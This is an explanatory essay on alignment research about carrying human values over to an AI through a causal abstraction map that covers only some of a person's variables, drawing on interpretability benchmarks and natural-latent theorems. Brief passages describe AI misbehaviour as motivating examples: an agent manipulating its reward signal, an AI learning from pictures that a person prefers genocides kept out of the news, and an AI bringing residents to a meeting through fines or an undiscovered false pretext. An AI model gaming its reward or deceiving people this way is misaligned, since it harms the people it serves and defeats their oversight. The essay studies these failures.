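# Transferring human values through a causal map that covers only some of the human's variables

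## Two causal models of one world and a map that covers part of one

A causal model is a mathematical description of how a system's features depend on one another. Unlike a statistical summary, it also predicts what would happen if someone changed one of those features.

The same world can have many causal models, which can differ in how detailed they are. A person wondering whether to call a neighbourhood meeting might think in four or five variables, such as whether people trust each other and whether they will cooperate afterwards. An artificial intelligence (AI) advising that person might track thousands of more detailed variables, such as who sent which message to whom and where each resident was at eight o'clock. To act on the person's behalf, the AI needs a way to translate its own variables into the person's. There may be a clear recipe for some of the person's variables but none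 for others, either because nothing in the AI's model corresponds to them or because nobody has found what does.

Causal abstraction is the study of when one causal model counts as a coarser version of another, and researchers in that field have worked out what a good connection between two models requires. The question of why a person's values should depend on that connection belongs to decision theory and to a smaller literature on agents whose goals refer to a model of the world they have since replaced.

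### Structural causal models and interventions

Causal modeling grew out of the biologist Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s, and most current writers use the structural causal model, a formalism from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) defines such a model by four parts. These are the variables the model explains, the outside influences it does not explain, an equation for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the outside influences. Each equation gives a variable's value from its direct causes and some of the outside influences. As long as no variable is directly or indirectly a cause of itself, the model can be run like a computer program that draws the outside influences at random, then solves the equations in order from causes to effects until every variable has a value. A full assignment of values is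 a state of the model, and the distribution over the outside influences determines each state's probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the equations with a gas grill. The knob can be set from 0 to 3, and three other variables are each 1 for yes or 0 for no: whether the gas supply is on, whether someone presses the igniter, and whether there is meat on the grill. The gas level equals the knob setting times the gas supply, the flame equals the gas level times the igniter, and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times the meat variable. With the knob at 3 and the other three at 1, the meat comes out well done.

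An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer determine it. It replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the grill, somebody could get a low flame regardless of the gas by pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match. This replaces the equation for the flame with "Flame = 1". The meat comes out rare, but the knob and the gas level stay at 3, because intervening on the flame changes its effects but not its causes. In contrast, someone who saw a low flame on an undisturbed grill could infer something about the gas.

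That difference between seeing X = x and setting it can reverse a decision. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five, without knowing it. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas do not cause migraines, but eating one is a sign of the deficiency, so the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she has eaten a banana and about 0.12 given that she has not. If she sets the variable herself, the probability is 0.26 whether she eats one or not. Suppose a banana is worth 1 to her and a migraine is worth −20. If she treats her choice as evidence, the expected value is about −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining, so she should abstain. If she treats it as an intervention, the values are −4.2 and −5.2, so she should eat the banana.

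Most readers will side with the second calculation, which causal decision theory recommends. The encyclopedia entry leaves the question open, because an agent who knows she is intervening would no longer believe that the deficiency drives her choice, and the two calculations would then agree. But it seems settled that the two probabilities are different quantities. Schooltink and Zennaro, following Pearl, sort causal questions into those about observing, acting and imagining what would have happened otherwise. An AI that does things for a person needs answers about acting, and Schooltink and Zennaro note that these do not in general follow from answers about observing.

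### A coarse model, a fine model and the map between them

A litre of gas holds about 10²² molecules, but an engineer who cares about temperature and pressure doesn't need to model each one. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, start from cases like this and ask when two models can both be causal models of the same system. They answer that the two should agree about the effects of interventions. If heating the gas raises the pressure in the model of temperature and pressure, then making the corresponding change to the molecules' motions in the molecular model, and calculating the pressure from the result, should give the same rise.

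In transferring values, the coarse model is the human's, whose variables a person's values refer to, and the finer model is the AI's. The literature calls them the high-level and low-level models. A function called an abstraction map, usually written τ, computes the human's variables from the state of the AI's model. A second function, ω, maps interventions in the AI's model to the corresponding interventions in the human's model.

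With these in hand one can state the condition that Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, call interventional consistency. Acting in the AI's model and then translating the result must come to the same thing as translating the action and then acting in the human's model. Let A stand for the state of the AI's model and H for the state of the human's. Then, for every state h of the human's model and every intervention i in some agreed set,

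P(τ(A) = h | do(i)) = P(H = h | do(ω(i))).

The AI's model supplies the left-hand side and the human's model the right-hand side.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example of a fine and a coarse causal model of the same vote. A campaign can air either or both of two advertisements before 99 people vote on a proposition. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and all members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The fine model has a variable for each vote, while the coarse one has only the three group totals and the winner. With suitable probabilities in the coarse model, airing an advertisement there gives the same distribution of totals as airing it in the fine model and adding up the votes by group.

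Interventional consistency depends on the agreed set of interventions, so the same map can satisfy it for one set and fail it when more interventions are added. Beckers and Halpern allow interventions on the advertisements but not on single votes, since it is unclear what forcing voter number three to vote yes would correspond to in a model that has only totals. Exact consistency is rare in practice, as Felekis and colleagues point out, partly because a coarser description discards information and partly because maps learned from data are approximate. They and others therefore measure the size of the mismatch, which they call abstraction error.

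There is some reason to think a capable AI has a causal model even if nobody built one into it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly, under a large enough range of changes in its environment, must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, whatever its architecture or training. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that one can recover the dynamics of an environment from the choices of an agent that can pursue many different goals in it. This result is causally weaker, because an agent can generalise across tasks without knowing how variables at the same moment affect one another. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their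 surroundings. These theorems make it reasonable to speak of the AI's model, but they don't guarantee that a person would recognise its variables.

An abstraction map is partial if it yields values for only some of the human's variables. Those are the mapped variables, and the rest are unmapped. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) and *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) also use partial maps, but in a different sense: their maps are undefined at some states of the finer model. The closest formal concept to the partial map defined here is Schooltink and Zennaro's embedding, in which a detailed model describes only a sub-system of the coarse one. In their main example, a simplified ecosystem of deer, squirrels, predators and hunters, a second detailed model supplies what the first lacks. There may be no such second model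 for a person's values.

### Why values need translating

A utility function assigns each state of the human's model a number for how good the person considers that state. Cheryl's utility function takes bananas and migraines as inputs. An AI with a complete biochemical model of Cheryl but no variable for migraines could predict what every molecule in her body would do under each course of action and still lack the inputs that function needs.

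In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) posed the problem for a single agent that upgrades its own model of the world. Suppose an agent models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum theory, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The agent then cannot evaluate any state of the new model until it translates its goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model includes. Moving values from a person to an AI has the same form, except that the old model belongs to the person, who keeps using it, and the new one belongs to the AI.

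Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, set out the two-party version in causal terms. He modelled a human as an agent that has a causal model and maximises expected utility by the rules of causal decision theory. Real people are much less orderly, but this strengthens the argument, because a difficulty that arises even for such an orderly agent is not caused by human disorder. Most variables in the agent's model are latent, meaning that the agent infers them and never observes them directly. Its utility depends on these latent variables. For example, people want others, including those they will never meet, to be happy and not just look happy. Yet some latent variables may match nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

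One way to try to avoid translation is to define the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when the world model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical universal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build artificial agents care about changes in the environment, any signal is only a proxy for those changes, and an agent may try to manipulate the signal. Wentworth gives the example of an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of those worlds a genocide is under way, but few of the pictures show it, so the AI learns that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news.

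Alternatively, the AI could plan inside the human's model, where the utility function is well defined. But that model may be wrong about what an action leads to, and some of the AI's possible actions may not fit into it at all. Wentworth mentions how genetic engineering would have looked to premodern thinkers. The AI therefore has to choose between a model that predicts well, in which the values may be undefined, and the human's model, which defines the values but may predict badly.

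A complete abstraction map solves this problem. We can translate each state of the AI's model into a state of the human's and apply the utility function there, which is the core of de Blanc's proposal. A partial map gives values for only some of the utility function's inputs, so we can't calculate the utility. Partial maps don't seem rare, either. Wentworth expects a concept like "tree" to pick out a pattern that even an alien intelligence would recognise, but he doesn't expect this of "ghost", and most people's models presumably contain variables of both kinds.

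### The residents' meeting

This small example, including all its numbers, is invented to illustrate the difficulty. A person thinking about the residents of a building has a model with four variables, each either 0 or 1.

| Variable | Meaning of the value 1 | Direct causes | Probability of the value 1 | Partial map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Residents trust each other | None in the model | 0.5 | Gives no value |
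| X | A meeting takes place | W | 0.8 if W = 1; 0.2 if W = 0 | Gives a value |
| Y | Residents cooperate | X and W | 0.1 + 0.3X + 0.5W | Gives a value |
| D | Residents receive respectful treatment | None in the model | 0.5, whatever X is | Gives no value |

The probabilities are shorthand for equations with outside influences. For example, cooperation (Y) is 1 if a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 falls below 0.1 + 0.3X + 0.5W. Trust (W) makes both a meeting (X) and cooperation more likely, roughly as the potassium deficiency did for the banana and the migraine. Here, though, the meeting itself also makes cooperation more likely. D has no effect on anything else in the model, but a person may still care about it.

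The AI's model is far more detailed. The partial map can compute from that model's state whether a meeting takes place and whether the residents cooperate, but no available function computes W or D from that state.

The AI's model distinguishes three routes to X = 1, which the human's model does not. An invitation produces the meeting and changes nothing else. Fines also produce the meeting, but they lower the probability that W = 1 to 0.1 before the residents decide whether to cooperate. The third route is a false pretext that nobody ever discovers, which produces the meeting and sets D to 0 but changes nothing else. These effects on trust and respect are assumptions of the example. Although the AI can tell the routes apart, the partial map gives it no way to register their effects on W or D.

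In the human's model, all three routes are the same intervention, do(X = 1). Treating them as one can be reasonable. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of putting out a light bulb by flipping the switch or removing the bulb, a choice that hardly matters to someone who only wants the room dark. Among the residents, however, the choice of route might matter a great deal.

A partial map therefore leaves the AI with a shortened version of the human's model that contains only X and Y. It is unclear what this version implies about meetings and cooperation without the trust that influenced both. It is also unclear what acting on it involves, since "set X to 1" may mean an invitation, a fine or a lie. A further problem is what happens to the person's values if they involve W or D. Someone who wants the residents to trust each other, or who objects to luring them into a room under a pretext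 even if they never find out, has a utility function with inputs that the map does not provide.

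## Deciding which human variables have a counterpart

The residents' example specifies which of the person's variables the partial map covers, but with a real AI, someone has to find this out. The AI's model is usually inside a neural network, whose state at any moment is a long list of unlabelled numbers. Finding a counterpart for a given human variable means determining whether some part of that list plays the role that the variable plays in the human's model.

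A counterpart of the residents' trust should respond to whatever changes trust in the human's model, and changing it should have the same effects that changing trust has there. Correlation is not enough, because some numbers in the network may rise and fall with trust without affecting any of the AI's predictions. Researchers can check directly what changing a number does because they can overwrite any part of the network's state and run it again, which they can't do with the residents.

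### Transplanting part of one run into another

The standard test is the interchange intervention. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models, illustrates it with two-digit addition. The human's model here is the school method of adding the ones digits, carrying a one if the result is ten or more, and adding the carry to the tens digits. The intervention tests whether some part of a language model is the counterpart of the carry.

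1. Run the network on a base input, such as 17 + 25. The carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Run it on a source input, such as 30 + 47, where the carry is 0, and save the values of the candidate part.
3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite the candidate part with the saved values and let the rest of the computation continue.
4. Make the same change in the human's model. Adding 17 and 25 with the carry set to 0 gives 32.

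The test succeeds if the network also answers 32. One success proves little, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the share of successes, the interchange intervention accuracy. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give a formula for it. In simplified notation, for a human variable V and a set D of pairs of a base input b and a source input s,

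accuracy(V) = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(b, part ← part(s)) = H(b, V ← V(s))].

N is the network's output after the transplant, and H is the output of the human's model after the corresponding intervention. The bracket is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. This checks interventional consistency for a single variable, but only on the final output and only for values that some actual input produces.

The candidate part is rarely a single number, since a network can spread one variable over many numbers and use the same numbers for other purposes. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for directions in the space of possible states of a layer, one stage of the network's computation. It rotates the layer's states from both runs, exchanges a few of the rotated coordinates, reverses the rotation and resumes the network's computation. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's answers match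 those of the human's model as often as possible, and the researchers then measure accuracy on new inputs.

An interchange intervention can also reveal that a part of the AI's model represents more than it should. In the invented example of the residents, suppose a building has W = 0 and X = 0, and the random number for cooperation is 0.6. The part that supposedly represents the meeting is then given the value it has for a building where W and X are both 1. In the human's model, setting only X to 1 raises the threshold for cooperation from 0.1 to 0.4, which is still below 0.6, so the residents should not cooperate. If the AI's model now predicts that they will, the part probably represents trust as well as the meeting, and changing both would raise the threshold to 0.9.

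*PLOT* (2026) points out that a successful transplant identifies a way to intervene but not a function from the network's states to the variable's values, so it does not yet provide an abstraction map. One could build such a function by labelling each state of the part with the value that the human's model gives the variable on the same input. This should work if states with the same label have the same effects.

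### Scores for individual variables

Mueller and colleagues tested several hypotheses about the algorithms that small open language models use. One was that a model answers a multiple-choice question by first working out the position of the right answer and then looking up the letter at that position. Another was that, for questions about cities, a model stores a city's continent, country and language separately. The table gives DAS's percentage accuracy at the best layer.

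| Task | Human variable | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | Position of the answer | 93 | 91 |
| | Letter of the answer | 97 | 100 |
| Multiple-choice science questions | Position of the answer | 88 | 84 |
| | Letter of the answer | 94 | 99 |
| Facts about cities | Continent | 85 | 83 |
| | Country | 67 | 64 |
| | Language | 70 | 70 |
| Two-digit addition | Carry | 35 | 65 |

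There is strong evidence that the position and the letter have counterparts in the network, partly because the test could distinguish them. In some pairs, the base and source questions differed in both the order of the answers and the letters. For those pairs, transplanting the position should yield the base question's letter at the source's position, while transplanting the letter should yield the source's letter. DAS found parts of the network that produced each result.

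The carry was harder to find. The best of five methods scored 44 in Gemma and 65 in Llama. Half of the test pairs combine two sums at random, and in about half of those the transplant should change nothing, so transplanting a part with no effect would already score about 25. Mueller and colleagues put the Gemma results at chance and saw only faint signs of success in Llama. Yet Llama gets 96% of these additions right, so a network can be good at a task without anyone finding in it the variable that people use. Llama may have no carry variable, or it may encode the carry in a form that a rotation cannot separate from everything else.

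Later work has not changed this much. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a community competition on the same benchmark, in which one team added non-linear steps to DAS. For Llama, the best scores for a city's country and language both rose to 79, but the best score for the carry stayed at 65. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry in four-digit addition, using two versions of a model at different stages of training. The transplant produced the exact expected answer in 1.6% of new problems for one version and 12.5% for the other.

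DAS is hard to use for variables like trust because it needs a human's model that someone can run, and pairs of inputs whose correct answer after the transplant is known in advance. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) presents a method that needs neither. In the paper's main comparison, the method at its best layer matched or beat DAS on all but two combinations of model and variable, where it trailed by about a point. On the facts about cities, however, it did worse than DAS throughout. It is unclear how well either method would work for a variable that people disagree about.

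Scores between chance and 100% are also hard to interpret, because an average doesn't show where the failures are. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a small language model to compute "(a and b) or c" for three conditions a, b and c. DAS found an early candidate for the final result with an accuracy of about 78%. The researchers then linked each pair of inputs for which the transplant worked in both directions, and looked for groups in which nearly all pairs were linked. In the main group, "a and b" was false for most inputs, so the result depended only on c. The candidate could match the final result there by tracking only c, but it failed where "a and b" was true.

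A candidate counterpart for trust could behave the same way, matching the person's variable in ordinary buildings but something else in a building that has just introduced fines. Its average score would not reveal this if few test cases involved fines.

### With unrestricted maps, every variable has a counterpart

All of these scores depend on how freely the search may rearrange the network's state before selecting part of it. DAS allows only rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible function may recode the state of each layer, any algorithm aligns perfectly with any network, provided that five assumptions hold.

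- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always lead to different states.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to match the order in which the algorithm computes its variables.
- The network solves the task.

None of these is very demanding. The researchers show that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, almost surely satisfies the second before training if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, because the final layer may be so narrow that some outputs can never be the most likely one. In practice, language models seem able to produce all of them. The fifth excludes only networks that few people would want to analyse.

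Roughly, the result holds because a layer's state identifies the input exactly, so a flexible enough recoding can compute the variable's value from the input and store it separately. After a transplant, the recoded state may not correspond to any actual input, and the recoding can map it to whichever network state produces the desired answer. The recoding carries out the algorithm, and the network contributes little beyond preserving the input and producing an output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

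The theorem establishes only that such maps exist, so experiments tested whether they can be learned in practice. One used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In each sentence, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the receiver. The hypothesised algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, the alignment was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models cannot do the task. The 410-million model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training. In a smaller network built to compare pairs of inputs, the most complex map scored over 80% before the network had been trained. The theorem does not cover these untrained networks, because it assumes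 a network that solves its task.

Geiger and colleagues trace this problem to early philosophical attempts to define when a physical system, such as a brain, carries out a computation. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, carrying out a computation becomes trivial. David Chalmers replied that the system must divide into parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, but the theorem shows that it excludes too little when the parts can be chosen freely.

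The most common reply is to restrict the maps to linear ones, such as rotations. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps approached a perfect score only for the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance, which seems right for a good test. However, there is growing evidence that networks encode some variables non-linearly, and a linear search would miss those. Sutter and colleagues leaned towards linear maps here but could not formally justify the choice. The linear maps also sometimes scored above the network's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

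Another reply is to require that the map work on inputs unlike those in its training. The non-linear map failed this test when the sentences contained only new names. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction are the most promising place to look for an answer. This seems right to me as a minimum requirement, but it has limits, since the learned maps did carry over to new inputs of the same kind. One can also report how the score rises with the map's complexity. Researchers who trained simple classifiers to read variables off a network's state debated the trade-off between score and complexity for years without settling it.

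### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. Suppose one direction in a network's state separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and another pushes the next verb towards the singular or the plural. English grammar does not connect the two, but a linear map can combine them, so that transplanting a difference in gender moves the state along the direction for number. The test then makes it look as if the network uses plural verbs for women.

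They trained such a map on a Pythia model and obtained strong effects from it. They also proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever the network has two such directions and the inputs are sufficiently separated along them. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

The same thing happened with the carry. In Llama-3.1 8B, the transplants failed with rotations alone but succeeded when the researchers added a free linear transformation of just two coordinates. They then deleted those two dimensions from the network's state. Its addition accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The network does not seem to rely on the two dimensions the map identified, though this is not conclusive because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

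In a genuine case, the agreement of verbs with singular or plural subjects, each input already lay in the region of the state space that produces its own kind of answer. In the parasitic cases, the inputs all lay in a region where moving the state did not change the answer, and only the transplant took them out of it. A false counterpart of trust could arise in the same way, from a direction that distinguishes friendly buildings and an unrelated direction that raises the predicted level of cooperation.

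The claim that trust has a counterpart in the AI's model is incomplete until we state which maps are permitted, which inputs are used and how the match is scored. The claim is more convincing if the map also works on unfamiliar inputs and if the network performs worse when the part matched to trust is removed. Both tests are especially important if the AI will act on the variable, because its actions may create situations unlike any test input.

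### When a counterpart must exist

Researchers use interchange interventions to search a particular network. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask instead which variables another agent's model must contain in some form, whatever its internal structure. They consider two agents who assign the same probabilities to two observables, O₁ and O₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Let L be the person's latent variable and M the AI's.

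Two conditions matter. A latent variable mediates between O₁ and O₂ if they are independent once its value is known:

P(O₁, O₂ | L) = P(O₁ | L) P(O₂ | L).

A latent variable L is redundant over two observables, O₁ and O₂, if either observable alone determines it, so that L = f₁(O₁) = f₂(O₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. If O₁ and O₂ are also independent given L, then L is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Measuring either of two distant portions of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one portion provide almost no further information about those in the other.

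The theorem assumes that L and M both mediate. If L is also redundant, then L is a function of M. Conversely, if L is a function of every mediating variable the AI might use, then L is redundant and therefore a natural latent.

Whatever O₁ and O₂ have in common must pass through M. Since L can be read off either of them, they have L in common, so M must determine it. For the converse, the AI could use O₁ itself as its latent variable, because O₁ trivially mediates between itself and O₂. L must then be a function of O₁ and, by the same argument, of O₂.

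The guarantee is only that the AI's variable, M, determines the person's variable, L. M may contain a great deal that L does not. An abstraction map needs M to determine L, not the reverse. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other.

Exact redundancy is rare, but the result tolerates errors. Measure the failure of mediation by ε_med, the information in bits that the two observables still share once M is known, and the failure of redundancy by ε_red, the largest uncertainty about L that remains after seeing only one of the observables. The uncertainty about L that remains once M is known is then at most

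H(L | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. M is the bias, and L is the more common result in a batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. L is usually the same in both batches but may differ if the coin is nearly fair, so ε_red is about 0.058 bits. The bias therefore determines L to within about 0.12 bits.

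Trust would not qualify with the meeting and cooperation as the two observables. It comes fairly close to mediating, with an error of about 0.065 bits because the meeting itself makes cooperation more likely. But it is far from redundant. The person starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about W, and still has 0.72 bits after learning whether a meeting took place, or 0.63 bits after learning whether the residents cooperated. The bound is then at least 1.44 bits, which exceeds the initial uncertainty, so it guarantees nothing.

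Trust might do better with other observables. In a variation on the invented example, the residents have 50 occasions to leave a key with a neighbour. Each time, they do so independently with probability 0.8 if W = 1 and 0.2 if W = 0. If the occasions are split into two batches of 25, the majority in either batch gives the right value of W more than 99.9% of the time, which leaves less than 0.005 bits of uncertainty about W. If the AI has a variable that fully explains the connection between the batches, that variable determines trust to within about 0.01 bits.

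Whether real trust is like this is an empirical question. Neighbours may trust each other with keys but not with money, and then the two kinds of evidence would point to different answers. The theorem also assumes that the person and the AI make the same predictions about the two observables. This assumption may fail exactly where the AI's model is better, and its better predictions are one of the reasons for using it. The theorem guarantees that a function from M to L exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find that function, which may be very complicated.

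A variable that fails the conditions can still have a counterpart, but there is no assurance that every adequate model must contain it. For example, respectful treatment (D) is independent of both the meeting and cooperation, so neither observable provides any information about it. But the AI can tell a false pretext from an honest invitation, and somebody might one day work out how to compute D from such differences.

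### Ways of being unmapped

A partial map might give no value for a variable for several reasons, which have different implications for the human values that depend on that variable. In the simplest case, no map in the permitted class scores better than chance, as with the carry in Gemma-2. A wider class might contain one that does, though the results on non-linear maps are a reason to be suspicious of it.

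A lack of candidates can also reflect a limitation of the test, as it does for D. An interchange intervention compares outputs, and D affects no other variable in the human's model. Any part of the network that doesn't influence its predictions about meetings and cooperation would therefore pass with a perfect score, so the test cannot distinguish D's counterpart from a useless number. Searching for D requires another output that depends on it, such as the person's own judgments about how respectful different cases are.

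Other variables, such as trust, may have several candidate counterparts that disagree. The AI's model could contain one quantity that tracks what the residents do for each other and another that tracks what they write about each other. The two might match in nearly all past data but diverge after a fine, when people keep lending their keys but start to complain. More test cases could show which one the person means by trust.

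Different candidates may also fit different cases. Pîslar and colleagues trained a small language model to add three numbers and looked inside it for the sum of each pair. In the middle layers, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sums of the other pairs, but all three fitted only partly. The researchers concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs.

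Some human variables have a counterpart only when taken together with other human variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), following Beckers and Halpern, defines a constructive abstraction as one that gives every human variable its own separate block of the AI's variables. Two models can match exactly under interventions even without such blocks.

In a small circuit from Geiger and colleagues, one model has a variable B₁ for whether the first two inputs are equal and a variable B₂ for whether the last two are equal. Another model has B₁ and a variable E for whether B₁ and B₂ agree. B₁ and E together determine B₂, but neither does alone. Changing B₁ without changing B₂ therefore requires changing E too. A partial map could still cover B₁ and B₂ as a pair. It would be worse if the AI tracked only whether trust and respect were both present, because that would often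 leave open whether each one was present.

Finally, a variable may refer to nothing, like the happiness of ghosts in Wentworth's earlier example, or it may refer only in part. The philosopher Hartry Field described partial reference in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), using Newton's term "mass" as an example. Relativity theory has two quantities that could be the counterpart of Newton's mass. Relativistic mass is a body's total energy divided by the square of the speed of light, and it grows as the body moves faster. Proper mass is the same for all observers. In Newtonian physics, momentum equals mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, and a body's mass does not depend on who measures it, which is true only of proper mass.

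Field argued that no fact determines whether Newton's word "mass" referred to relativistic mass or rest mass. In his account, the word partially denotes both. A sentence containing the word is true if both readings make it true, false if both make it false, and otherwise neither true nor false. For slow bodies the two quantities are almost equal, so most of what Newtonians said about the mass of everyday objects was approximately right on either reading.

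Unlike an ordinary disagreement between candidates, this one can't be settled by learning more about how Newton used the word "mass". His beliefs about mass pick out a single quantity only if they are all true, and some are false. Trust might be similar. Suppose the person firmly believes both that trusting neighbours lend each other their keys and that trust never survives a fine. If the AI's model contains one quantity that fits the first belief and another that fits the second, but none that fits both, searching the network more thoroughly will not reveal which of the two quantities the person values.

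## Removing the unmapped variables from the human's model

The partial map in the residents' example gives values for the meeting (X) and cooperation (Y), but the person's model also contains trust (W) and respectful treatment (D). To check whether the AI's model agrees with the person's, we need a version of the person's model that contains only X and Y and still makes the same predictions about them. Crossing out W and D is not enough, because the equations for X and Y refer to W. (The AI's model has surplus variables too, but they matter only when testing the map.)

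Marginalizing a probability distribution means adding up the probabilities over all values of the unwanted variable. A causal model implies a different distribution for each intervention, and marginalizing the model should preserve each of these distributions over the remaining variables.

### Substituting one equation into another

Removing a variable V takes three steps.

1. Wherever V appears in another variable's equation, replace it with the right-hand side of V's own equation.
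2. Add V's outside influences to those of each equation that contained V.
3. Delete V and its equation, and redraw the graph to match the new equations.

In the earlier gas grill example, removing the gas level makes the flame equal to the knob setting times the gas supply times the igniter. The knob and the supply are now direct causes of the flame.

The second step is easy to get wrong when V has several effects. Willig, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Do Not Marginalize Mechanisms, Rather Consolidate!*, describe two variables that both copy a third, random one and therefore always agree. If each copy receives its own version of the random equation, the two may draw different values. The remedy is to draw the random number once and use it in both equations as an outside influence.

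### What each position leaves behind

The effect on the graph depends on where the removed variable was.

| Position of the removed variable | Example | What remains in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Between a cause and an effect | The gas level, between the knob and the flame | An arrow from the cause directly to the effect |
| Common cause of two variables | Trust, which influences the meeting and cooperation | A two-headed arrow between the two |
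| Cause of one variable, with no causes of its own | The igniter, which influences only the flame | Nothing, but the effect becomes more random |
| No effects | Respectful treatment | Nothing |

This way of redrawing the graph is called latent projection. *On statistical and causal models associated with acyclic directed mixed graphs* (2025) traces it to Verma and Pearl in 1990 and notes that the order of removing variables makes no difference. It also takes little computation. *Linear-Time Primitives for Algorithm Development in Graphical Causal Inference* (2025) shows that it is computationally equivalent to checking, for every pair of points in a graph, whether a chain of arrows leads from one to the other, which computers can do for graphs with thousands of variables.

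A variable can occupy several of these positions at once. Suppose trust depended on how long the residents had lived in the building, and the map covered length of residence. Removing trust would then leave arrows from length of residence to both the meeting and cooperation, as well as the two-headed arrow between the meeting and cooperation. Evans (2014), in *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks*, simplifies the problem by drawing an arrow from each cause of a hidden variable to each of its effects, then deleting the arrows into the hidden variable. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) proves that this changes no prediction about observing or intervening on the remaining variables, even if the data cover only selected cases, such as buildings that answered a survey.

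The graph still doesn't show whether three variables share one hidden cause or each pair has its own. If trust influenced three mapped variables, removing it would leave a two-headed arrow between each pair, and so would removing three separate causes that each influence a different pair. A single hidden coin toss can make three variables always agree while each is 1 half the time. Three independent pairwise causes cannot do this, because a variable that always agrees with another can depend only on the cause they share. To agree with the third as well, it would have to depend only on a different, independent cause, so it would have to be constant.

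Evans proves that no ordinary graph can represent all such distinctions, however many types of arrow it has, and proposes graphs in which one edge can join three or more variables. The equations can represent these distinctions because they show which outside influences each variable shares with the others. It is therefore safer to treat the equations as the reduced model and the graph as a summary of them.

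### Two theorems and their conditions

Rubenstein and colleagues prove two theorems about when a model with some variables removed is interventionally consistent with the original. The map between the two models discards the values of the removed variables.

Their Theorem 9 allows deleting variables without effects, meaning those that appear in no other variable's equation. This holds even if some interventions act on these variables, because translating an intervention drops the part that concerns them. Respectful treatment (D) is such a variable, so luring the residents to a meeting under a false pretext, do(X = 1, D = 0), becomes do(X = 1). The reduced model gives the right probability of cooperation, but a person who cares about D has lost something that the reduced model can't represent.

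Theorem 10 covers variables that have effects. If the model has no causal loops and no intervention in the agreed set acts on the removed variables, substitution yields a consistent reduced model in which every intervention keeps its original form. The theorem also requires a definition of causal models that lets the outside influences on different variables depend on each other, which many textbook definitions forbid. Under those definitions, the theorem would fail whenever a common cause was removed.

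The grill example shows why the condition about interventions is essential. If we remove the flame as well as the gas level, the meat's doneness equals the product of the knob setting, the gas supply, the igniter and the meat variable. This equation is correct as long as the flame comes from the gas. If someone lights a low flame with kerosene while the knob is at 3, the meat comes out rare, but the reduced model still predicts that it will be well done. The substitution is valid, but the prediction is wrong because the intervention acted on a variable that the reduced model no longer contains.

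Trust affects other variables, so only Theorem 10 can justify removing it, and only while nobody intervenes on it. An invitation to a meeting satisfies this condition, but a fine that lowers trust does not. The person's model is not enough to determine which of the AI's actions avoid intervening on trust, because that depends on how the AI brings about the meeting.

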